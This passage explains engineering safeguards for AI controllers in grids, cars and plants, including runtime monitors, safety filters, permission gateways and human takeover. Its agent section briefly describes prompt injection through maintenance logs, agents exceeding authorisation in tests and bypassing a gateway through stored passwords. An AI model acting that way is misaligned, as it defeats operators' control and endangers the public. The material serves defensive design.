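where *z* must be 0 or 1. Setting *z* to 1 forces *y* to equal *x*, and setting it to 0 forces *y* to be zero. The conditions therefore reproduce the unit exactly. The verifier writes them for every unit, sets the range of demand to cover, and asks an optimisation program for the inputs that would break an operating limit by the largest amount.

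In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) found that this guaranteed worst case could be up to ten times as large as the worst error found in ordinary testing. A neural network that caused an overload of at most 2 megawatts in testing might therefore cause one of 20 megawatts. The worst errors occurred at the edges of the training range, such as when demand was highest. Training the network on a wider range than it would face in use reduced these errors.

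Scale makes this difficult, because a network with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of *z*, or about 10³⁰. Optimisation programs can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the work still grows quickly. The full equations for alternating current make it harder because they multiply voltages together. National grids have thousands of connection points, but *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites an earlier attempt to find the exact worst overload on a grid model with 39, which had not finished after five hours.

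Researchers can save time by replacing the exact equations with looser ones that are easier to solve. The result is still a valid upper limit on the error, but it may be too high to be useful. If a line has 10 megawatts to spare and the method proves only that the error is below 15, the result doesn't show whether the network is safe. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) instead includes the worst-case error in training so that the network learns to reduce it.

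Such a proof would be valuable for a network that makes one well-defined calculation. But it applies only to the grid model and range of inputs that the verifier chose, and retraining the network would require a new proof. It also covers only a single decision, so it cannot guarantee that an agent's switching will keep a grid safe for a week.

### Many AI controllers on one grid

A controller that passes every test alone may still cause trouble when its neighbours use AI too. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, studied this at RAND with a simplified model of an electricity system. Some operators in the model generate power and others buy it for consumers. At each step, the model selects one operator at random to change how much it generates or uses. The probability that the operator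 chooses a particular amount is proportional to

e^(*T* × payoff),

so better-paying choices are more likely, especially when *T* is large, but poor choices remain possible. Everyone's payoff falls when generation and consumption don't match.

The researchers gave AI to between one and twelve operators of each type and ran each arrangement 50 times for 1,000 steps. They tested four possible advantages of AI separately: a wider choice of actions, more frequent decisions, more reliable communications and a greater chance of choosing the best action. Only the wider choice caused a decline. In that test, operators with AI could jump to any level of output or consumption, while the others could move only a little from their current level.

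With one or three AI users of each type, the system stayed close to its best overall result. With six or more, a growing number of runs dropped to a much worse state and stayed there. In that state, overall welfare (everyone's benefits and costs, combined with a penalty for mismatched power) was about 300 times further below its maximum than in the runs with few AI users. The paper does not report what percentage of runs dropped.

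Operators with AI occasionally made a very large bad choice, and the next operator to act often could not make up for it. Operators without AI also made bad choices, but these were small enough for others to correct. RAND's summary for general readers gives a different explanation, that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the model does not represent such confusion.

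The result is weak evidence that AI itself would harm a real grid. The researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and the working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. Their model does not include overloaded lines or cascading failures. They also tested the four advantages separately, so they never simulated AI with both a wider choice of actions and better judgement in choosing among them, which is what a utility would hope to buy.

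The model does support the narrower conclusion that large, uncoordinated changes are harder for other operators to correct than small ones. Limiting every operator to small changes avoided the worst state, but overall welfare still ended about 65 times further below its maximum than it did with a few AI users, so a limit can also be too tight. Utilities could look for a suitable limit by testing their controllers together on a simulated grid. RAND recommends that regulators set up protected test environments and require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system. Testers would need these reports to know which controllers to include.

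## Limiting what the AI can do while it runs

Neither testing nor formal proof can yet show that a learned controller will act safely in every situation on a road or a grid. Engineers therefore surround the controller with simpler parts that they can verify and that can override it. These parts enforce limits on the system's state or actions, which together are called a safety envelope. In Google's data-centre cooling, for example, the site's own control system enforced the safety limits.

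With an envelope in place, engineers have to prove that it works, rather than that the AI is always right. This is usually easier, but the proof still depends on assumptions about sensors, equipment and the behaviour of other people.

### The Simplex architecture

Computer scientists developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. The system repeats these steps many times a minute or even many times a second:

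1. The complex controller reads the state of the equipment and proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the equipment safe if the command went ahead.
3. If it could, the command goes to the equipment. If not, the simple controller takes over.
4. Once the simple controller has brought the equipment well back inside its limits, the monitor lets the complex controller resume.

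Suppose an AI system controls how fast liquid flows into a tank that overflows at 10 metres. The simple controller can only close the inlet valve, which takes 10 seconds. The level rises by at most 2 centimetres a second, and more slowly as the valve closes, so it can rise up to another 10 centimetres after the valve starts to move. The simple controller can therefore prevent an overflow if it starts closing the valve when the level is at or below 9.9 metres.

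*Recoverable* states are those from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains, designers commonly shrink this set by the largest change in state possible between two checks. If the monitor checks the tank once a second, it has to switch to the simple controller at 9.88 metres. This calculation does not depend on how the AI chooses the flow.

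This safeguard depends on the valve and the gauge. If corrosion slows the valve to 15 seconds, the level can rise another 15 centimetres and the tank overflows. If the gauge sticks at 9 metres, the monitor never switches to the simple controller. A power cut could disable the AI, the monitor and the simple controller together, so plant designers often choose a valve with a spring that closes it when the power fails.

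Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried the method on a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The complex controller was a small neural network trained in simulation, and the simple one was a standard control formula. The monitor combined the pendulum's angles and speeds into an instability index, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller could recover. The monitor switched to the simple controller when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. Without that gap, control might have kept switching back and forth between the two. In one trial, the pendulum was losing its balance under the network's control after a strong push, and the simple controller took over and recovered it.

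Both controllers ran on one chip, but software called a hypervisor kept them separate. The network had no direct access to the sensors or motor, and the monitor also switched to the other controller if the network's output arrived late. This mattered because the motor needed a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest output in 10,000 samples took 3.98 milliseconds.

The experiment shows that the mechanism works but does not guarantee that it always will. Nesti and colleagues checked the recoverable region by varying the pendulum's simulated properties by 5%, and they acknowledge that such sampling cannot rule out every error. They also did not predict the pendulum's next state, so a single bad command could in principle carry it beyond recovery between checks, though this never happened in their trials. Both controllers and the monitor relied on the same two position sensors, so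 one faulty sensor could have caused errors in all three.

Finding the recoverable states is harder for a car because other vehicles move. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that calculates every position the car could soon reach. It switches to a collision-avoiding controller if any of these positions overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach. These calculations can need more computing power than a small on-board computer has. The monitor can also switch controllers more often than necessary, since a car in dense traffic could almost always reach a position where another car might be.

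The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that an aircraft system for preventing crashes into the ground rolls the wings and pulls up. A controller can also keep recalculating a safe path and follow the last one it found if the next calculation fails. A robotaxi can use a path to the kerb, but on a power grid the simple controller has to be a conventional one that keeps the power on.

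### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the AI's command completely, which can make control jerky or waste a command that needed only a small correction. A control barrier function lets engineers correct the command as little as possible. They choose a function *h* that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one, so it works as a measure of the remaining margin. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy

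d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*),

where d*h*/d*t* is how fast the margin changes and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but more and more slowly as it runs out. When it reaches zero, it cannot shrink at all.

For a chemical reactor that must stay at or below 100 °C, engineers could set *h* = 100 − *T* and *α*(*h*) = 0.1*h*, with time in minutes. The inequality becomes

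d*T*/d*t* ≤ 0.1 × (100 − *T*).

The AI may heat the reactor by 4 degrees a minute at 60 °C but by only half a degree a minute at 95 °C. If it commands 2 degrees a minute at 95 °C, the filter reduces the rate to half a degree a minute, but it does not change a command for a quarter of a degree a minute. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual rule for the correction, which is to choose the permitted command with the smallest squared difference from the original.

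Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, proved that a system that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the inequality stays safe. Some earlier methods never let the margin shrink, which would have prevented any heating even at 60 °C. Ames and colleagues applied their method to lane keeping and to adaptive cruise control, which is meant to hold a chosen speed and keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The filter enforces the safe distance as a strict limit and lets the car depart from the chosen speed when the two conflict.

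The proof assumes accurate readings and an accurate model. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees low, the filter keeps the reading at or below 100 °C while the reactor can reach 103 °C. If the reaction adds 0.2 degrees a minute that the model leaves out, the temperature can slowly rise to 102 °C. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under such disturbances the system is only guaranteed to stay within a somewhat larger set of states than the engineers wanted. If the engineers know how large the disturbance could be, they can allow for it by setting the limit a few degrees lower.

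The equipment must also be able to carry out at least one permitted command. Suppose the reaction produces so much heat that the temperature rises by half a degree a minute even with full cooling. Above 95 °C, no available command satisfies the inequality, so the filter has no permitted command to issue just when one is needed. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives ways to check in advance whether this can happen, but only for systems whose equations are linear.

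A filter can also leave the system stuck, even when it prevents harm. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filter can create unintended resting points or make the system repeat a cycle forever. For example, a vehicle heading straight for an obstacle might stop in front of it and never go round. Stopping there satisfies the filter's inequality, but a robotaxi that did so could block a fire engine.

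### A safe following distance and its effect on traffic

A safe state in traffic is harder to define than a temperature limit because it depends on what other drivers might do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a definition called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car surrounded by traffic cannot rule out being hit, so the model is designed to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash.

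One rule sets the gap a car must leave behind another in the same lane. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it reasonably could, and that the rear car accelerates during its response time before it brakes. The minimum gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *w*² ÷ 2*c*,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* and *w* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time, *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the braking it can be sure of, and *c* is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

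Take two cars at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour. Let the response time be half a second, the acceleration 2 metres per second squared and the front car's braking 8. If the rear car can be sure of braking at 4 metres per second squared, the gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

If each car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, the number passing a point in an hour is 3,600 × 20 ÷ (*d* + 5).

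| Braking assumed for the rear car | Braking assumed for the front car | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m | 2,670 |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 65 m | 1,020 |

Assuming that the rear car can brake harder raises the lane's capacity by 68%, with no change to the AI or the road. The gain is real only if the cars can brake that hard. Suppose a car follows at 22 metres but worn tyres limit its braking to 4 metres per second squared. If the front car makes the emergency stop assumed in the formula, the rear car hits it at about 12 metres per second, or 27 miles per hour.

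A fleet operator has a commercial reason to assume strong brakes, and its passengers cannot check the assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, and point out that assuming the worst about the front car, as in the last row of the table, would prevent normal traffic flow. A sensible compromise would be to require evidence from brake tests and a larger gap on wet roads, although the car would then have to recognise that the road is wet.

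When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must finish responding within *ρ* and then brake at least as hard as *b* until the gap is safe again. An on-board computer can calculate the limit for each nearby car separately and apply the strictest one, without analysing every combination of movements. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that the same-direction rule prevents collisions if its assumptions hold. The required braking can be harsh on passengers and waste fuel, according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), which is another reason for the normal driving software to keep a larger gap most of the time.

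The proof does not cover errors in measuring the gap. The robotaxi that drove into an articulated bus was tracking the front half of the bus, so a distance rule that used the same tracking would have measured to the wrong half. A separate radar that triggers braking for any large object ahead would be a better safeguard against this error. But Popov and colleagues caution that no existing safety concept for perception or driving decisions guarantees freedom from accidents.

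### Independent protection in plants and grids

Process plants had safety envelopes long before they had AI. A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings a plant to a safe state when a reading passes a limit. For example, if an AI system normally holds a reactor at 8 bar, the safety system might shut off the feed at 10 bar. The AI should not be able to change the 10-bar limit or hold the feed valve open.

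IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for these systems, uses the integrity levels described earlier. Unless the ordinary controller itself meets the standard, designers must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Even if an AI controller has excellent test results, they must therefore make the protection strong enough for one that fails that often.

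Independence matters more than the quality of either part. Suppose the AI drives the pressure past the limit once in ten years, and the protection fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the reactor loses both once in

10 × 100 = 1,000 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of the AI's errors come from a faulty pressure sensor that the protection also uses. The protection cannot respond to those errors, so the yearly rate becomes

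0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.011,

or about once in 92 years. Sharing one sensor has made the accident eleven times more likely. A separate sensor of a different type avoids most of this increase, whereas a second sensor of the same model could fail for the same reason.

Protective equipment can also fail unnoticed because it rarely has to act. A shut-off valve that seizes once in 50 years on average is out of action about 1% of the time if technicians test it every year, and about 5% of the time if they test it every five years. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but nobody had fitted the padlock that kept it in working order, and the petrol overflowed and exploded.

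An AI controller can make accidents more likely without altering the protection system. If it raises a reactor's operating pressure from 8 bar to 9.5 to increase output, small disturbances will reach the 10-bar limit more often. Each time, a seized valve could cause an accident, so engineers should repeat the safety calculation whenever the AI changes how close the plant runs to its limits.

Protective relays do a similar job on a grid. Because they work from their own measurements, a faulty AI controller cannot stop them from clearing a short circuit unless it can change their settings. But engineers choose those settings for expected arrangements of the network. Suppose a relay trips at 1,200 amperes, and a short circuit would normally draw 3,000. If the AI reroutes power through a weaker part of the network, the same fault might draw only 1,000, and the relay would not respond.

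Relays also protect equipment rather than customers' supply, and a relay that disconnects a line the AI has overloaded could start a cascade like the one in 2003. A grid therefore needs a check on the AI's actions before they take effect. Conventional software can simulate each proposed action, followed by the loss of each component in turn, and reject any action that would break the N-1 criterion. With 1,000 components and 10 milliseconds per calculation, this takes ten seconds on one processor, which is fast enough for dispatch every five minutes but too slow for frequency control.

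This check probably uses the same estimate of the grid's state as the AI, so if that estimate shows an open breaker as closed, both will be wrong. If the check rejects everything the AI proposes, conventional control has to take over.

### Permissions for software agents

Software agents based on large language models present a different problem because they choose among tools as well as numerical settings. An agent might read alarms, search manuals, write a switching plan and send commands through several programs. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, issued a second edition of its AI guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), partly because the use of agentic systems was growing across the sector.

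Telling an agent never to open a breaker makes that action less likely but does not prevent it. The model might misinterpret the instruction or stop following it during a long task. Because the model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, an attacker could also hide a command in a maintenance log, an attack known as prompt injection. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents had done things they were not authorised to do during tests.

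A utility should therefore enforce permissions outside the model. The agent has no password for the equipment and sends each request to a gateway, an ordinary program that engineers can inspect and the agent cannot alter. Similarly, the neural network in the pendulum experiment could reach the motor only through the verified software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. For an agent that manages batteries, the gateway might apply rules like these.

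| Request | Gateway's response |
|---|---|
| Read a battery's charge | Allow |
| Change a battery's output by up to 1 megawatt | Allow, up to 20 megawatts across all batteries in five minutes |
| Open a breaker | Hold until an operator approves |
| Change a relay setting or the agent's own permissions | Refuse |

The limit on the total is essential, because many small changes that each obey the rules could otherwise add up to a large one. The utility also has to apply this limit to the combined changes of all its agents, since one agent may pass part of its task to another.

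A gateway fails if the agent can bypass it, for example by running code on a computer that stores an engineer's password. The gateway can also approve a harmful request that is within the rules, such as discharging batteries that the grid will need an hour later. Holding a request for an operator to review helps only if the operator has the time and information to judge it.

General rules for managing AI leave most of this engineering to the utility. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reviews the main international and US frameworks and finds that they specify what an organisation should govern, but not where software should check an approval or how it should block an unsafe request. *A-CPES* (2026), a reference framework for agents in energy systems, goes further by placing every agent inside an outer layer that specifies for whom the agent is acting and who is accountable. It also relies on existing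 limits, such as device settings, the N-1 criterion and the enforced separation of control networks from office networks.

The most detailed proposal for the electric sector is the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), which Suhail Ahmad Rana published as a preprint in April 2026. Its 111 controls cover 11 areas of risk (Rana, *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*). Utilities would add them to NERC CIP, the mandatory cybersecurity standards for North America's main power grid. Rana argues that no mandatory standard yet covers tampering with a model, gradual loss of accuracy or the influence of AI outputs on operators.

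If Rana is right, a utility could comply with every mandatory rule and still let an agent act on a corrupted model. The framework would be useful as a checklist for finding such gaps. But Rana, who also offers advisory work in this field, reports no results from a working utility. Because a list of controls can't block a command, the utility still has to build the gateway and try to break through it before giving an agent access to equipment.

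## Keeping a driver or operator able to take over

A safety envelope protects against dangers that its engineers foresaw. For other dangers, many companies rely on a person at the wheel or in the control room who can take over. Automation can make every step of taking over harder, from noticing a problem to acting on it.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known explanation is in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the ones that nobody could specify. These are often the hardest, and they tend to arise when something has already gone wrong.

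Automation removes the practice that would prepare an operator to take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This sense of timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years only watching the process may control it like a beginner. Yet taking over from a failing system requires more skill than usual, because the process is already behaving abnormally.

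Operators need general skill and up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. In plants under manual control, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do so.

Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. The operator cannot repeat the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Judging a learned model's decisions is even harder because there may be no written rules to check them against.

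### Experiments on vigilance, trust and takeover time

Bainbridge drew on research into vigilance rather than an experiment of her own. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and to report its rare double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for much more than half an hour when little happens on it. A road offers more to look at than Mackworth's dial, but a driver supervising a good automated system may wait just as long for something to correct.

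People also check a system less when they trust it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 by giving participants several simulated tasks at once, one of them automated. Participants caught far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

As a result, a better system may bring a smaller gain in safety than its designers expect. Suppose a supervised car makes a dangerous error every 10 miles and its driver catches 999 errors in 1,000, so one error goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. Engineers then reduce the errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver has stopped paying close attention and catches only half. One error now goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles, so the supervised car is only twice as safe even though the system makes a thousandth as many errors.

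Other researchers have used simulators to measure how long drivers take to resume control. Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds acted sooner but generally handled the situation worse. Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over at motorway speed when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and typically took longer if they had been reading than if they had been watching the road.

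Participants in a simulator know they are in an experiment and that no crash can hurt them, so these times may not match those on real roads. Still, the times vary so widely that designing for the average driver is risky. If 5% of drivers need longer than the time allowed, a fleet that makes 10,000 takeover requests a day will get 500 late responses a day.

### The time budget at 130 km/h

A handover is safe only if

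time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until harm.

A car at 130 kilometres per hour covers 36.1 metres a second, so it travels

36.1 × 10 ≈ 361 metres

during a 10-second handover. If the driver needs one second to notice the request, five to understand the traffic, one to decide and two to act, only one second remains. A driver who needs 26 seconds would travel about 940 metres before taking control.

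UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later one allows up to 130 km/h and lane changes, according to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* dates the higher limit to 4 January 2023.

The regulation treats 10 seconds as a minimum waiting time rather than a deadline after which the car may crash. When the system asks the driver to take over, it must keep driving. If the driver does not respond, it normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to bring the car to a stop, although it may start sooner after a severe failure. For an event that the system can plan for, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop without the driver's help. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 metres per second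 squared takes another

36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres,

so the system has to make the request at least 524 metres before the event. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough.

A handover cannot deal with a sudden hazard. A car at 130 km/h reaches an obstacle 150 metres ahead in about four seconds, so the system has to brake or steer by itself. Stopping in a motorway lane also exposes the car to traffic from behind, even if the system follows the regulation exactly. The rules may change again. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party considered a proposal in January 2026 that would amend this regulation and ten others as part of a review of how well they suit automated driving.

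### Tempe: a monitor who was not watching

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was in control, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, examined video from inside the car. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the operator had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her phone was streaming a video throughout the trip.

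| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but never classifies her correctly |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could see her |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back its braking for one second, as Uber designed it to |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
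| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The alert left only a fifth of a second, which is too short for anyone to take over. Uber's design therefore depended on the operator seeing the danger without help from the system.

The operator's inattention was the probable cause, but Uber had made it more likely and more dangerous. Five months earlier, the company had removed the second person from its test cars. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving, to avoid interference between the radars. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed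 to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real benefit would probably have been smaller.

A company that counts a human monitor as a safety measure needs evidence that the monitor is watching. Uber later put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

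### The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots without the information they needed

The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were trying to control their aircraft but lacked information about MCAS, the software counteracting their inputs. MCAS, which used no AI, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. False readings from one sensor triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

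Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, the software pushed the nose down again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times. To stop it for good, the pilots had to recognise the fault and use two other switches to cut power to the motor in the tail.

Boeing had made this harder to work out. In 2016, it got approval from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, to remove references to MCAS from the crew's manual, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. An alert meant to show that the sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

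Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond immediately. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the other effects of a faulty sensor. The accident crews also faced a shaking control column and warnings that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. According to Business Jet Traveler, in a simulator a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault, although federal guidelines assumed four seconds.

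The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew used the power switches on the same aircraft and landed safely. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know what had worked. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches too, but the aircraft was already set to fly nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the power later came back on and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

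A plant operator who disconnects an AI controller has to take over the plant in the state the controller left it, perhaps with a tank nearly full and a pump running at its limit. Designers should test whether people can recover from such states with all the alarms that would sound in a real failure.

### The 2003 blackout: operators without alarms

Operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had far more time before the 2003 blackout than any driver or pilot in these accidents. Their control room's alarm software stalled at 14:14, but they did not know this and took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

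The computer that ran the alarms failed at 14:41, and its backup failed at 14:54. Each failure triggered an automatic page to the computer staff, who restarted the main machine by 15:08. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not check this with the operators. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected. Neighbouring grid organisations phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators discounted the reports because they conflicted with what the operators believed about their own network.

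FirstEnergy's alarms had stopped almost an hour and a half before an operator told the computer staff at 15:42. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* explains that the company had no periodic check of the alarm processor. The Sammis–Star line disconnected soon after 16:00, and the blackout spread from that point.

The operators lost most of the time they had to respond before they noticed anything was wrong. A simple safeguard is to send a test alarm through the whole system every minute and have a separate timer sound a warning if it does not arrive. This matters even more if an AI system filters or summarises alarms. The test should then pass through the AI as well, because if the model wrongly dismisses an alarm, the operator receives nothing, just as if the computer had stalled.

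### Keeping skills in the control room

The operators of early automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack those skills. Real events may provide little practice. If an operator has to take over from an AI controller once every two years, and five crews share the shifts, each crew takes over about once in ten years.

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to have operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This maintains their timing and keeps them aware of the current state of the process. But a utility would sensibly schedule manual operation for quiet hours, so the practice would mainly preserve the skills for routine control. Manual control may also be less efficient than the AI during those hours.

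Simulator drills can cover emergencies too dangerous to create on real equipment. A basic simulator can teach operators how the process generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. With two drills a year, a crew would practise 20 times for each real takeover in the example. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of a specific response to each fault.

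Research on pilots suggests that drills should train thinking as much as handling the controls. In a study published in 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation usually did for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. Grid operators do different work, but they also have to diagnose problems from incomplete readings. If the instructor announced the fault before a drill, they would not practise diagnosis, the skill they most need to practise.

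The cost of training therefore doesn't fall as automation improves. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need people, might require the most spending on training. A company whose safety case relies on operators taking over should subtract this cost from the savings it counts from AI control.

### Driver monitoring, displays and shared control

Cameras can detect when a driver looks away or closes their eyes, and the system can sound a warning or begin stopping the car. Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. When the car requests a handover, it must switch off any films or games on its built-in screens.

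Camera monitoring would probably have caught the operator in Tempe within minutes, but cameras are better at measuring where people look than what they take in. Plant managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge noted that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else could go undetected.

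Better displays can help operators understand a problem faster, particularly if they show how much the automation is compensating. Suppose a cooling controller keeps a room at 22 °C while a pipe slowly clogs. It opens the valve a little further each day, so the temperature stays normal until the valve cannot open any more. A display of the valve's position, with its usual range marked, would reveal the problem weeks earlier. Bainbridge also advised keeping essential information permanently in view, so operators don't have to search through screens in an emergency.

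A display cannot make every decision understandable. Bainbridge argued that if operators must check a computer's individual decisions, the computer has to use a method and speed they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. A utility that wanted operators to check an agent like the winner of the 2020 grid competition might have to restrict it to simpler actions and accept worse results.

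Shared control keeps the person involved because they and the system both act on the same equipment. For example, a lane-keeping system can gently turn the steering wheel while the driver holds it. The driver feels which way the system is steering and can push harder to overrule it. This should make takeovers faster, because the driver's hands are already on the wheel. However, shared control saves little labour, and the driver and system can work against each other if the system treats a deliberate swerve as an error.

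In a control room, people and software can divide tasks according to how busy the operator is. In one early experiment that Bainbridge describes, people performed a single simple task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex simulated cockpit. In another, computer advice made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's. Software should therefore take over whole tasks when the workload is high, and the operator must always know which tasks it has taken.

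### Meaningful human control

A person can be present and able to act but have little control over the outcome. Campaigners and diplomats popularised the term "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, where they worried that soldiers would approve a machine's choices without understanding them. In 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand both the system and their own moral responsibility for what it does.

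These conditions don't require anyone to supervise each action. A protective relay can meet them if it disconnects short circuits as intended and the engineer who chose its settings can explain and answer for those settings. Uber's test car did not respond properly to an obvious reason to brake, because its design did not allow for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. The operator could have braked, but she had no say in that design or in the decision to disable Volvo's emergency braking. Prosecutors charged her and not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

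The main weakness of the idea is that a company could meet the second condition on paper by naming a responsible engineer. There may be nobody who understands a large learned model well enough. One practical check would be to ask the engineer to predict what the system will do in a set of simulated situations, then run them. If the predictions are often wrong, being responsible for the system gives the engineer little control over it.

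### When a human backup adds risk

Some engineers conclude from this evidence that certain tasks are safer without a human backup. Even Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She argued against building a process if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

A human backup can also cause accidents by intervening when the system is right. Suppose an AI system makes 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 hours, and the backup catches six of them but causes five accidents by intervening mistakenly.

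| | Accidents without a backup | Accidents with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| System with a tenth of the errors | 1 | 0.4 + 5 = 5.4 |

The table assumes that every uncaught error causes an accident. The backup helps slightly at first, but once the system improves, the backup makes it more than five times as dangerous. This result depends entirely on the invented rates, so a company should measure how often people correct the system's errors and how often they make things worse.

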